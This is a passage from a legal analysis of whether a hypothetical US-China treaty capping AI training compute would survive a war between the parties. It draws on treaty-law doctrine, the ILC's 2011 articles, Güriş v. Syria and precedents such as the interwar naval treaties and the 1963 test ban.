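| Surrender of hardware or chipmaking equipment | Nothing, for items already handed over | Completed act |
| Compensation already paid to chip owners | Nothing | Completed act |
| Compensation still owed to chip owners | Payment | Accrued claim, similar to a debt |

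A single provision can involve both a completed act and a continuing promise. Suppose the Executive Council finds that a country has broken the agreement and orders it to give up 10,000 chips, as Article XI allows. The country has handed over 6,000 when war breaks out. It could not use the war as a reason to demand those chips back. Its duty to hand over the other 4,000 would be a continuing promise, which a judge might suspend or end.

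A completed act also has a limited effect. A country that had destroyed its surplus chips could not undo the destruction, but it might be able to replace the chips if the war released it from the controls on chip production. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, so the destruction would constrain a country less over time.

The draft agreement does not promise compensation. Scher and colleagues mention it only in their commentary, where they suggest that the United States could gather chips by taking them under the Constitution and paying the owners. War with China would not affect an American company's claim to that payment, even if the war ended the treaty.

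A company might also argue that it had a vested right to finish a training run if, for example, war began halfway through a run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP that inspectors had approved in writing. This argument looks weak because the Society in the 1823 case owned its land outright, while the company would have only a permission that others could withdraw. The draft lets the technical body pause an approved run if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. A whistleblower who had already received asylum under Article X would have a better claim to a vested right, although the land cases concerned property and not personal status.

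#### Chips that a country still owns

Consolidated chips are the hardest to classify, because their owners still own them after the move to a declared facility and can keep using them for permitted work, remotely if necessary. Suppose an American company moves 2,000 chips into a monitored data centre and war with China begins a year later.

China could argue that consolidation was a completed act, because the United States carried it out on time and the parties expected the new arrangement to last. On this view, consolidation resembles a treaty that fixes a border, where a later war does not change the border it set.

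The United States would have a stronger reply. When a country cedes land, ownership passes to the other country, but the American company still owns its chips and China has gained no property in them. The arrangement limits American AI development only as long as the company leaves the chips where they are and continues to allow the monitoring. A judge would therefore probably treat the original move as a completed act and the duty to keep the chips in place as a continuing promise.

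The same reasoning applies to chips under seal, because the duty to leave a seal unbroken continues after the single act of fixing it to a cabinet and lasts as long as the seal. If the operator has powered the chips down because the checks were inadequate, Article VII requires inspectors or approved devices to keep verifying that they are off, so the obligation is still partly unperformed.

Negotiators could move the arrangement closer to a completed act by changing who owns or controls the hardware. Scher and colleagues mention the possibility of placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if a party withdrew. If a neutral country had already received the chips and held title to them, the case would look much more like a cession. A lease might also help, given Lord Dunedin's remarks about contracts tied to property. But a judge would look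 at the substance of the arrangement. In 1919 a litigant failed to persuade the House of Lords that a 99-year contract to supply iron ore was comparable to a lease.

The drafters also discuss switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. Using such a switch would be a completed act. If a switch were installed but unused, the chips would still work, and the duty not to remove it would be another continuing promise.

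### Political treaties and the 1912 rules

*Karnuth* also listed treaties of friendship, alliance and the like among those that war ends. These treaties have a political character and aim "to promote relations of harmony between nation and nation". If the AI agreement belonged to this group, a judge might decide, without examining each limit separately, that the war had ended it.

A fuller list appears in the Institut de Droit International's *Règlement concernant les effets de la guerre sur les traités* (1912), a set of rules from a private association of international lawyers. Under Article 1, war generally leaves treaties between the belligerents in existence, but under Article 2 it automatically ends two classes of treaty. The first includes alliances, guarantees, protectorates, spheres of influence and, more generally, treaties "of a political nature". The second includes any treaty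 whose application or interpretation directly caused the war.

The 1912 rules have never bound any court. In 1985 the association that adopted them passed a new resolution that did not repeat the automatic rule for political treaties. A judge today would probably treat the 1912 rules as evidence of what lawyers once thought, but a government seeking release from the AI limits could still cite them alongside *Karnuth*.

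Whether the draft agreement is political depends on what the word means. It clearly is in a broad sense, since two rival powers would be limiting a technology that both regard as vital to their security. Some of its provisions also resemble those of an alliance. Article I requires each party to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders from developing superintelligence. The Executive Council can act only if Washington and Beijing agree, which would be difficult if they were at war.

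The 1912 list also includes treaties of "contrôle". The word is listed next to protectorates, so it most likely refers to one state's supervision of another's affairs and probably not to arms control.

There is a good argument that the core limits are not political in the narrower sense. An alliance depends on friendship, and Sutherland described the right of passage as resting on mutual trust. Scher and colleagues assume no such trust between the United States and China, so they put verification at the centre of the agreement. The stated purpose of the training ban is to prevent human extinction, which would be just as important if the two countries were enemies. On this view, the joint governing bodies look political, but the limits on training do not.

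A judge could act on that difference. Under Article 3 of the Institut de Droit International rules, war ends only the political clauses of a mixed treaty, unless the treaty is an indivisible whole. A government that wanted to be released from the entire AI agreement would argue that it is indivisible, because the training limits rely on the monitoring, which relies on the joint bodies. If the training limits survived, Article 4 would require the belligerents to observe them wherever practicable. Each country could depart from them only as far, and for as long, as the necessities of war required.

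The class for treaties that caused the war should not apply to the hypothetical conflict, which begins over something unconnected with AI. It might apply if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre because it suspected a secret training run, and a general war followed. Applying the agreement might then be the direct cause of the war, and Article 2 would end the agreement just when the dispute over AI was most serious. China could object that Article 5 of the rules exempts treaties that states make in view of war, and that the clause on Protective Actions was written with hostilities in mind.

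The 1912 test would also be easy to manipulate. Courts applying it would identify the cause of the war from official documents either government issued before the fighting began. A government that wanted to escape the limits could accuse its opponent of secret AI training in its final diplomatic note, even if the real dispute was over territory. A judge could insist on other evidence that the AI dispute had directly caused the war, but the rule's wording points to the governments' own statements.

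## What the parties intended when the text does not mention war

The label "continuing promise" does not settle what happens to the training ban, so a judge could ask instead whether the parties meant the ban to apply in war. Cecil Hurst, the chief legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, defended this intention test in a 1921 article. He argued that treaties, like private contracts, last as long as the parties intended, so whether a treaty survives the outbreak of war depends on what the governments intended when they made it.

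Zrilič (2022), in *Armed Conflicts and the Law of Treaties*, places Hurst in an "intention school", whose members presume that a treaty continues unless the parties expressly or implicitly intended otherwise. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011) quotes a similar argument from another British lawyer, Lord McNair. He thought treaties that lay down general rules of conduct survived war because a reader can usually infer that the parties meant to create permanent law.

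Judges look for this intention mainly in a treaty's words and subject, as Sir John Leach did with "heirs and assigns" in *Sutton v Sutton*. The parties' later conduct can also be evidence of it. Suppose American and Chinese developers had stayed under the 10^24 cap during an earlier naval clash, and both governments had said that the agreement required it. A judge could take this as a sign that neither government expected fighting to end the cap.

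The test's main weakness is that negotiators seldom think about a war between their own countries, or prefer not to write about it. A judge who looks for an intention that nobody formed will end up deciding what sensible governments would have wanted. Benjamin Cardozo did something close to this in *Techt v. Hughes*. He treated a provision as "presumably intended to be limited to times of peace" if it was inconsistent with the nation's policy or safety in wartime, and he did not need evidence about the negotiators. Zrilič traces the rival compatibility test to this weakness in the intention test.

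A tribunal can also treat a treaty's silence about war as a reason to find that war suspended it. A 1993 protocol required Ethiopia to pay pensions to its former state employees who had become Eritrean after Eritrea's independence. The two countries later went to war, and in 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, an arbitration body, held that the war had suspended the protocol, partly because an intention to keep it operating during hostilities was "not plainly apparent from the text".

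A government that wanted release from the AI limits could use the same words, because the draft agreement also lacks a plain statement. But the commission also relied on a belligerent's right to stop financial dealings with its enemy. Ethiopia would have been sending substantial sums to Eritrea during the war. Refraining from a training run does not require a country to send its enemy anything.

### The International Law Commission's order of inquiry

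The Commission's articles give the judge a sequence of questions:

1. Article 3 sets the starting point. Armed conflict does not automatically end or suspend a treaty.
2. Under Article 4, the judge looks for a term on how the treaty operates in armed conflict, and applies it if there is one.
3. Under Article 5, if there is no such term or it does not settle the matter, the judge interprets the treaty by the ordinary rules.
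4. Under Article 6, if the answer is still unclear, the judge considers all relevant factors. They include the treaty's subject, purpose, content and number of parties, and the conflict's extent, intensity and duration.
5. Article 7 refers the judge to an annex of twelve kinds of treaty whose subject matter suggests that they continue, at least in part.

Article 3 helps a defender of the AI limits only by ruling out the assumption that war automatically ends or suspends a treaty. The International Law Commission deliberately avoided a presumption that treaties continue, because it was not sure that existing law supported one. A judge would still need some positive reason, from the text or the nature of the agreement, to hold that the training ban continues during a war.

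The ordinary rules in Article 5 come mainly from the Vienna Convention. A judge gives the treaty's words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and uses the negotiating records mostly to confirm the result or resolve an ambiguity. Governments and the Commission's own members disagreed about whether to mention the parties' intention here, and the Commission left it out for two main reasons. Drafters rarely indicate what they want to happen in war, and when they do, they usually write a term that Article 4 already covers. Mentioning intention might also have revived a subjective test, when the states that negotiated the Vienna Convention had chosen to focus on what the text means.

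The Commission admitted that intention remains implicit in ordinary interpretation, and Zrilič still describes Articles 4 and 5 as largely a subjective test. The choice of words could nevertheless affect which evidence matters. For example, if an internal American memorandum showed that the United States delegation had privately expected the training ban to lapse in wartime, it would carry little weight under Article 5, because China never saw the memorandum and the text does not reflect that expectation.

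### Güriş v. Syria

An international tribunal first applied these articles in *Güriş v. Syria*, according to Zrilič. In 2004 the Turkish construction company Güriş decided to build two cement factories in Syria. It stopped commercial work there as security collapsed in 2011, and armed groups later looted, attacked and seized the plants. The company claimed compensation under an investment treaty between Turkey and Syria. Syria replied that the war had suspended the treaty from April 2011.

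The tribunal, which sat under the arbitration rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, rejected this defence in its *Final Award* of 31 August 2020 and found that Syria had breached the treaty. It held that the defence failed because Syria had not notified Turkey of the suspension, and that it would have failed anyway. Starting from Article 3, the tribunal looked for terms on armed conflict and found two relevant clauses, one promising investors "full protection and security" and the other dealing with losses they suffered in armed conflict. It concluded that the parties had meant the treaty to continue in wartime. It also noted that the annex lists agreements on private rights, which in the Commission's view include investment treaties.

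Zrilič thinks the tribunal inferred too much from the two clauses. The clause on wartime losses only required Syria, if it chose to pay compensation, to treat Turkish investors no worse than others. The clause shows that this duty applied in war, but not that every other duty did. He faults the tribunal for ignoring the possibility that some provisions can continue while others stop.

He also objects that the tribunal considered only one factor from Article 6, the treaty's subject matter. It left out other factors that made suspension more plausible: the treaty had only two parties, and the war was long and intense. Finally, he criticises the tribunal for treating the articles as customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law. He thinks the Commission wrote some of the articles to develop the law rather than record it.

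The award would be a useful but weak precedent for the AI limits. It shows that a tribunal may read a whole treaty as continuing because a few of its terms foresee armed conflict. But the Syrian war was mainly internal, although Syria accused Turkey of involvement, and investors needed protection from the kind of violence that occurred. An AI agreement, by contrast, would restrict two governments that were openly fighting each other.

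### The articles' standing at the United Nations

The Commission had recommended that states consider turning its articles into a binding convention at a later stage, but they have not adopted one. In its 2017 resolution *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties*, the UN General Assembly emphasised the articles' value as guidance, invited governments to use them as a reference, and agreed to return to the subject "at an appropriate time".

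Governments still disagreed about the articles' content. In the debate before that resolution, delegates asked whether civil wars should have the same effect on treaties as wars between states, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee Delegates Question Differences between Effects of Domestic, International Armed Conflict*. Several governments also criticised the annex as too broad or out of line with what states do. The United States told the committee that the articles were best used as a resource for states to consider in particular cases. An American judge hearing the AI case could therefore consult the articles, but would have little reason to treat them as binding against the government's view.

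### Purpose, duration and withdrawal in the draft agreement

The draft agreement has no term on general war, so the judge would have to interpret the text it does contain. Its preamble expresses alarm that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people". In their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". A defender of the limits could argue that parties who believed this cannot have meant to suspend the limits for the length of a war, since a single suspension might be enough for a breakout.

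This argument supports the general ban on superintelligence more strongly than it supports the numerical cap. Developers had already trained models above 10^24 FLOP without catastrophe, and the drafters treat the number as a guess. A government could accept that the parties meant to forbid superintelligence even in wartime, but deny that they meant to forbid a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP for a military logistics model.

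Article II makes that distinction harder to draw because it requires everyone to assume that unauthorised development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence. The parties would thus have agreed in advance not to argue about whether a particular large run was dangerous. That rule would be most useful in wartime, when neither side would believe the other's assurances.

After *Karnuth*, the agreement's "unlimited duration" adds little evidence that the parties meant the limits to survive war, and the drafters do not expect the restrictions to last forever. The preamble refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", and Scher and colleagues describe postponing it, potentially for decades, until developers can proceed safely. According to a note in If Anyone Builds It's *Article XV*, a companion version of the clause, treaties of unlimited duration can still end. Its example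 is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which the United States left in 2019. Still, the drafters had in mind that the limits would end because of progress in safety, which a war would not bring about.

The withdrawal clause is stronger evidence. It requires 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and makes a departing state give up its AI hardware, a requirement for which Scher and colleagues found no clear precedent. They included it because one country's departure could start a race that others would join. If the parties accepted these conditions for deliberate withdrawal, they are unlikely to have intended an unrelated war to release them immediately and let them keep their chips.

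A government seeking release would answer that the clause covers a different situation. The Commission left withdrawal out of Article 3 because withdrawal is a conscious decision by a state, while Article 3 concerns effects that the law produces automatically. Strict rules on withdrawal therefore do not prove that the parties had thought about the automatic effects of war. This is a fair objection, but accepting it would have an odd result. A country that faced a grave threat in peacetime would have to wait a year and give up its chips, while a country that started a war could begin a large training run the next day.

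### Force between the parties

Article XII is the closest the draft comes to a rule about war. It lets a party use Protective Actions against any state, including another party, on credible evidence that the state is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence in breach of the main limits, or is about to. The text gives these examples:

- cyber operations to sabotage AI development
- interception or seizure of chip clusters above the size threshold
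- military action to disable or destroy AI hardware
- physical disablement of facilities that directly enable AI development

Except in an emergency, the acting state must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must limit harm to civilians wherever practical. The state must publish a statement that identifies its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop if, for example, the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended, or the other side verifiably surrenders or destroys the hardware. The Executive Council then reviews the action.

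An unauthorised training run above 10^24 FLOP could be enough to trigger this article because of the assumption in Article II. The agreement therefore contemplates that China might bomb an American data centre, or the United States a Chinese one, while both remain parties. The Commission defines armed conflict between states as a resort to armed force between them, so such an airstrike would qualify, though a cyber operation that only corrupted some training code might not.

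The agreement would have to continue after such a strike, because if the strike suspended it, the attacker's duty to stop would disappear when it was needed. For this narrow type of conflict, Article XII works much like an express term under the Commission's Article 4.

Whether it also covers a war over territory is much less certain. A defender of the limits would rely on Justice Washington's 1823 remark about treaties that "deal with the case of war as well as of peace". The draft deals with missiles landing on data centres, so its drafters cannot have assumed that the limits depend on friendly relations. The tribunal in *Güriş* reasoned similarly from clauses that provided for armed conflict.

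The other side could use Zrilič's criticism of that award. Article XII shows that the parties meant it, and perhaps the limits it enforces, to apply during a certain kind of fighting, but not necessarily that they meant every provision to continue in any war. Its bans on reprisals and on wider military aims suggest that the drafters were trying to keep a strike from becoming a war. They may not have considered what would happen if a war began for other reasons.

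For the hypothetical territorial war, this second reading seems closer to the text. But the defender can answer that if a wider war released the parties, a country whose data centre had just been hit could free itself from the training ban by hitting back hard enough to start one. Enforcing the ban through the threat of strikes would then give that country a reason to escalate. A judge could reasonably conclude that the parties did not intend that result, at least when the war grew out of a dispute about AI.

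Negotiators might remove this evidence by omitting Article XII. Scher and colleagues note that similar agreements often leave the threat of force unstated and that theirs could do the same. They stated it to strengthen deterrence and limit misuse. Without Article XII, a defender would lose the only provision that mentions armed force between the parties.

### The agreement's dependence on verification

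The best evidence on the other side is the importance of verification. According to the preamble, the agreement's stability "relies on the ability to verify the compliance of all Parties". A government could argue that it accepted limits on its own AI only because it could check that its rival was complying, and that neither party meant to stay bound once inspections stopped.

The text partly contradicts this, because losing verification leads to tighter restrictions. Under Article VII, failed checks lead to a shutdown of the chips. Without inspectors, nobody could approve a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so the practical limit on new training would fall by a factor of 100. Satellite surveillance would also remain possible without the host country's cooperation.

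But the drafters probably wrote these rules with a single uncooperative facility in mind. In a war, the rules would require both countries to switch off most of their AI data centres as soon as the inspectors left. Two military powers are unlikely to have agreed to that without saying so clearly. A judge might therefore find that the parties intended the ban on very large runs to continue in wartime, but not every peacetime consequence of failed monitoring.

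### A fixed term or an easier exit

A different exit clause could change the reading. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (July 2026) considers when parties to a compute cap should be able to relax or leave it, and recommends a five-year agreement. Meanwhile, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering risks such as rogue AI and catastrophic misuse. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

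The five-year term would rule out any argument based on the cap being perpetual. It would also make continued restraint easier to accept, since each party would know when its duty ended. If war began six months before the term ended, a judge could hold that the parties had accepted the cap for those six months, after which it would expire unless the belligerents agreed to extend it. If the judge suspended the cap instead, the parties might dispute whether the five years had kept running during the war.

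The four-month notice period could support either side. It would give a government facing a wartime emergency a fairly quick lawful exit, so a judge would have less reason to infer another one from the text's silence on war. But it would also make the commitment looser and show that the parties valued their freedom to leave, which could favor suspension.

Finke chose four months for withdrawal so that the signatories would have time to leave and stay ahead if an outside country began to catch up. In Finke's scenario, that country obtains enough chips to match the leading signatories and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of such a facility so far took about four months. Finke did not design the exit for a war between two members, and would leave it out altogether if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

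An agreement with no withdrawal clause would be harder to interpret. The Vienna Convention generally allows no withdrawal from such a treaty unless the parties intended to permit it or the treaty's nature implies it. One could argue that parties who included no such clause meant the cap to apply in every situation, including war. But a judge might doubt that any government would accept a military restriction it could not leave, and therefore be more willing to treat war as an unstated exception.

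Listing the conditions for relaxing the cap would help its defenders more. Finke discusses several possible conditions, including a consensus among experts that AI has become safe enough and a joint global development project. If the final agreement listed such conditions but not war, a defender could argue that the parties had considered when the cap should loosen and had not chosen to include war.

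Finke's survey of existing treaties also includes a clause on war from the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. A party that tries to withdraw during an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends. An AI agreement with the same clause would leave little doubt that its parties had thought about war and wanted the restraint to continue. But no country with nuclear weapons has signed the 2017 treaty, which suggests that the states most affected by such a clause may refuse it.

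### If the wording does not settle the question

A judge who found the text inconclusive would turn to the factors in Article 6. One factor is the number of parties, which would weigh towards keeping the limits in force if many neutral countries had joined. The International Law Commission wanted, as a matter of policy, to reduce the effect of a war on treaties with many parties outside the fighting. This factor would not help preserve a bilateral agreement between the United States and China.

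The nature of the war would matter too. Caflisch says that air transport agreements, for example, may continue to operate in areas away from the fighting. Similarly, a brief naval clash in the South China Sea need not affect a cap on data centres in Iowa or Inner Mongolia. A long war in which both sides relied on newly trained models would make suspension more plausible.

The judge would then turn to the annex, which lists kinds of treaties that are rebuttably presumed to continue during war, in whole or in part. Arms control is not on the list. The Commission describes the list as purely indicative, so the omission does not mean that war ends arms-control treaties, but a defender of the AI limits would have to fit them into another category or argue without a presumption.

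A government seeking release would say that the draft belongs with arms control, since its preamble recalls "prior arms control and nonproliferation agreements". Zrilič includes disarmament treaties among the political treaties that writers and national courts generally regard as ended by war. His example is the Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015, which provided for a ceasefire and troop withdrawals in eastern Ukraine. He suggests that Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 would have stopped them from operating even if Russia had not already abandoned them. The AI limits differ from this example because an invasion defeats the purpose of a ceasefire, but fighting over an island does not itself break a promise about training runs. More relevant evidence would be how governments treated earlier arms limits, such as the naval treaties and the 1963 nuclear test ban.

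#### Permanent regimes and law-making treaties

The annex includes treaties that create a permanent regime or status. Lord McNair used this category to explain why war had not ended the treaties that made Switzerland, Belgium and Luxembourg permanently neutral. He accepted that these treaties were political, but their object was to create a lasting system. A defender of the AI agreement could say the same, since it places the world's AI chips under common supervision. The comparison is imperfect because most examples in this category concern territory, and the AI agreement is meant to last only until superintelligence is safe to build.

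The training ban could also be classed as a multilateral law-making treaty, which McNair defined as one that creates rules for the parties' future conduct without setting up a regime or system. The ban is a general rule of conduct, and the drafters want nearly every country to accept it. If most of the world had joined, it would look much like the conventions on health or narcotic drugs that writers place in this category.

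The draft as a whole fits less well, because it sets up an elaborate system and gives the United States and China powers that other parties lack. It would not be multilateral while those two countries were its only parties. Even if the draft fit well, the cap might not stay in force between enemies. In letters from 1948, the American and British governments said that non-political multilateral treaties had survived the Second World War, but that the fighting had suspended them between the belligerents, except for treaties made for wartime.

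#### Environmental treaties and founding instruments

The argument for treating the draft like an environmental treaty is that both try to prevent similar harms. The drafters believe superintelligence would threaten neutral countries and future generations as well as the belligerents, and Article I refers to the safety of "all life on Earth". But the draft does not regulate pollution, wildlife or natural resources, so a judge would have to define environmental treaties more broadly to include it.

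This comparison also carries a risk for the defender. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice asked whether states had intended their environmental treaties to impose "obligations of total restraint during military conflict". It did not think those treaties could have been meant to take away a state's right of self-defence. States only had to take the environment into account when judging whether an attack was necessary and proportionate. A court that read the AI agreement the same way might treat its fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP as one consideration among many. The defender could reply that the draft's cap is specific and applies directly to governments, unlike the general duties in many environmental treaties.

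The list also includes the founding treaties of international organisations, and the draft has many features of such a treaty, including a regular budget for its governing bodies and a Director-General who heads the technical body for a four-year term. The Commission's reasoning rests on the separate legal personality that most organisations have. The draft does not expressly give its bodies that status, although a judge might infer it from their functions.

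This category would probably protect the institutions better than it protects the limits. The technical body could survive the start of war, with its staff and records, but the Commission left open whether members at war would keep taking part or the organisation would suspend its work. A separate category, for treaties on the peaceful settlement of disputes, might preserve the draft's procedure for raising complaints. Neither category would by itself keep an American or Chinese developer under the training cap.

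### What an express wartime clause would settle

Negotiators could avoid most of these arguments with two sentences, for example: "Articles I and IV remain in force during an armed conflict between the Parties. On-site inspections stop when hostilities begin and resume within 30 days of a ceasefire."

The first sentence has a real model in an investment treaty between Germany and Papua New Guinea, which provides that it "shall remain in force also in the event of a conflict" between them. Under the Commission's Article 4, a judge would apply such a term without searching for an unstated intention or comparing the agreement with the annex. The cap of 10^24 FLOP would continue under treaty law, and neither government could treat the inspectors' departure as a breach.

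Parties who wanted more freedom in wartime could include a security exception, as some investment treaties do, to allow measures that the treaty would otherwise forbid. An AI agreement could let belligerents exceed the cap for defined military purposes but keep the ban on superintelligence. The draft has no such exception, which gives its defenders another argument that the parties did not want one.

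Even the two-sentence clause would still need to specify whether runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could go ahead without the inspectors' approval, and whether chips that nobody could monitor would have to stay switched off.

Clauses about war are very rare in investment treaties, according to Zrilič, though the Commission thought states should be encouraged to write them. American and Chinese negotiators might still leave the subject out, because including it would require them to discuss openly how each country would use AI in a war against the other.

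## How earlier limits on weapons and ships fared in wartime

Judges have hardly ever had to decide whether a limit on weapons survived a war, so the evidence comes mainly from what governments wrote into such limits and what they did when fighting began. This evidence is thin. The International Law Commission did not expect governments to send it much about their practice, and it warned that many apparent examples rest on some other legal ground. In most of the examples below, the government that wanted release from a treaty was not at war with the other parties.

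### The 1963 opinion on the nuclear test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It has no clause on war. Its first article also covers "any other nuclear explosion", and some American officials worried that these words might outlaw the use of a nuclear weapon against an enemy.

In 1963 the General Counsel of the US Department of Defense, its chief lawyer, considered whether the test ban prohibited the use of nuclear weapons in war. He concluded that "the treaty cannot properly be so construed". He reasoned that negotiators who outlaw a weapon in wartime normally state that the treaty applies in war, because war might otherwise suspend or annul it between the enemies. He cited *Karnuth* for that rule. The test ban had no language specifically prohibiting wartime use, so he presumed that it did not prohibit such use.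 The State Department's Legal Adviser agreed with his conclusion.

A government that wanted to be released from the AI limits could adapt this reasoning, because the draft agreement does not mention general war either. Later weapons treaties would help its case. The parties to the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce or use chemical weapons. If earlier negotiators knew how to make a ban on development apply in wartime, a judge might ask why the AI negotiators had not done so.

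The opinion does not fully support this argument, however, because it addressed the use of nuclear weapons against an enemy and did not decide whether the ban on tests would continue during a war. The United States and the Soviet Union might still have had to refrain from atmospheric tests while fighting each other. A training run is more like a test than like wartime use, since both develop a capability. Wartime use is more like running an existing model in a military operation, and the draft agreement already lets parties keep using their older models. Only the General Counsel's general presumption about silence would help a government escape the training ban.

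He hardly needed that presumption, because both sides had already said what the treaty meant. Richard (2016), then a lawyer at US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, sets out the history in *Legality of Nuclear Demonstration Shots in Wartime*, written in a personal capacity. President Kennedy told the public that the treaty would not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war. When American officials raised the point with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, he looked baffled and replied that the treaty was about tests and of course did not prohibit nuclear weapons.

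American and Chinese negotiators could similarly discuss training runs in wartime. If they gave the same answer, a judge would probably give it more weight than any presumption based on silence.

Richard's own subject, the demonstration shot, was a harder case. This is a nuclear explosion over an empty area, such as the open sea, meant to show an enemy one's resolve, and it could look exactly like an atmospheric test. According to a newspaper report from the early 1980s, NATO had considered one as a possible response to a Soviet invasion. Richard argues that the treaty would forbid such a shot in peacetime but not in war, because the parties meant to restrict only testing.

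By analogy, a government could argue that a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP for an air-defence model was part of its war effort and not the kind of development the draft AI agreement was meant to stop. The draft leaves less room for this argument than the test ban does, because the assumption in Article II applies whatever the run's stated purpose.

Two international lawyers who commented on Richard's article thought war might affect the whole test ban. Marco Roscini saw good arguments on both sides but was inclined to think war would suspend it. Erik Koppe thought it unlikely that the test ban, or any other arms control treaty, would remain in force during an armed conflict, partly because the Commission's annex does not list arms control. Both comments were short, and neither lawyer gave an example of a country that had stopped observing an arms limit because of a war.

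#### The Commission's removal of the opinion

The International Law Commission (2011) quoted the General Counsel's opinion in its July draft commentary, in a passage on treaties that regulate the conduct of war. The final commentary keeps most of that passage but leaves out the opinion. The Commission's daily bulletin, *Sixty-third Session (2011)*, notes that members adopted the commentary on the annex "as amended" on 4 August, but does not list the amendments. The Commission's *Summary record of the 3118th meeting* (2011), which covers the following day, does not mention the opinion.

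These records do not explain the change, but the quotation did not suit the passage well. The passage was about treaties that clearly apply in war, while the General Counsel was explaining why the test ban did not restrict one wartime activity. He also relied on a rule that war may annul treaties, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's articles and their emphasis on continuity. A lawyer could still cite the opinion as evidence of the American government's view in 1963, but not as a view the Commission endorsed in its final text.

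### Naval treaties with a wartime exit

The naval treaties between the two world wars did mention war. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their fleets. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty also capped total battleship tonnage at 525,000 each for the United States and the British Empire, and at 315,000 for Japan. These limits resemble a compute cap because they set a numerical limit on how much military capability a country could build.

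Article XXII allowed a party at war to suspend its obligations until the fighting ended, if it believed the war affected its naval security. It first had to notify the other parties that the emergency required this. The other parties would then consult about temporary changes to the treaty as it applied among themselves, and if they could not agree, any of them could suspend its obligations too. After the war, all the parties would meet to discuss whether the treaty needed changes.

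A party could not suspend two of its obligations:

- **Scrapped ships (Article XIII).** No party could turn a ship that the treaty had marked for scrapping back into a warship.
- **Ships built for others (Article XVII).** A party at war could not use warships that its shipyards were building for another country. Britain had done this in August 1914, when it seized two battleships ordered by the Ottoman Empire.

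The first exception could be a useful model for an AI agreement. A government might be free to exceed the training cap during a war but still have to leave surrendered or disabled chips out of use. A judge might reach part of that result without such a clause, because the surrender itself would be a completed act. The Washington treaty's exception went further by imposing a continuing duty not to reverse the disarmament.

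Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was ending the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. By then the United States, Britain and France had signed a new treaty in London. It dropped the limits on total tonnage but still limited the size of each type of ship, including a 23,000-ton limit for aircraft carriers. The parties also had to tell one another their building plans in advance.

The London treaty's wartime suspension clause was broader. Article 24 let a party at war suspend any or all of its obligations if it considered its naval needs materially affected. It had to notify the other parties promptly and specify which obligations it was suspending. After the war, the parties were to agree on a date for the obligations to resume.

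Britain suspended its obligations under the London treaty after war broke out in September 1939. In 1942 it began building an aircraft carrier designed to displace 36,800 tons, far above the treaty's limit.

When Britain suspended the London treaty, it released itself from promises to countries that were allied or neutral. Germany was not a party to the treaty, so the suspension did not test whether naval limits continue between enemies. Germany had separately agreed in 1935 to keep its fleet to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's, but Hitler denounced that agreement in April 1939, before the war began.

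#### What the exit clauses imply about a silent treaty

The naval clauses could support either side in the AI case. A defender of the limits would argue that the parties would not have needed a clause permitting suspension if war suspended their obligations automatically. The parties also required notice and agreed that two obligations would continue whatever happened, so they must have thought that naval limits could bind a country at war. On this argument, parties to an AI agreement without such a clause would have no right to suspend its limits because of war.

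A government seeking release would reply that every naval power already expected no country to keep its fleet small while fighting for survival, and that the clauses only recorded this expectation and made setting the limits aside more orderly. On this view, the parties to an AI agreement would have had the same expectation even if they did not write it down.

The defender's reading fits the wording better, but neither reading accounts for the clauses' other purpose, which was to serve a country at war with a state outside the treaty. Britain used them that way in 1939. War with Germany would not obviously have released Britain from a promise to the United States, so Britain needed an express right. The negotiators could have written the clauses for that situation without forming any view about how war would affect obligations between enemies.

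The naval treaties are better evidence of what governments were willing to accept. In 1922 and 1936, the leading naval powers insisted on clauses that let them quickly exit their building limits in wartime. This makes it less likely that the United States and China would silently give up a similar exit from limits on AI. But their negotiators would have had the naval clauses as models, so if an AI agreement had no such clause, the defender could argue that they left it out deliberately.

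#### Submarine warfare

The interwar naval negotiations also produced a restriction meant to apply during war. Under the 1930 London Naval Treaty, a submarine generally could not sink a merchant ship without first getting its passengers and crew to safety. This restriction had no end date, and Germany accepted it in 1936.

The Nuremberg tribunal, which tried German leaders after the Second World War, found in 1946 that Admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the rules on submarine attacks. It did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because Britain and the United States had also used unrestricted submarine warfare. The case is a rare example of judges applying a restriction from naval negotiations to conduct in war. But the restriction covered how submarines could attack, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether limits on building them would have stayed in force during the war.

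### The Load Line Convention in 1941

The load line on a ship's hull marks how deeply the ship may be loaded. The International Load Line Convention of 1930 set common standards for these lines because overloaded ships are more likely to sink. Any party could leave on a year's notice, but the convention did not provide for immediate suspension in an emergency.

By the summer of 1941, the war had made cargo space scarce, and ships could carry more if loaded more deeply. On 9 August, President Franklin Roosevelt suspended the International Load Line Convention in American ports and waters for the duration of the emergency. The United States was still neutral and did not enter the war until December.

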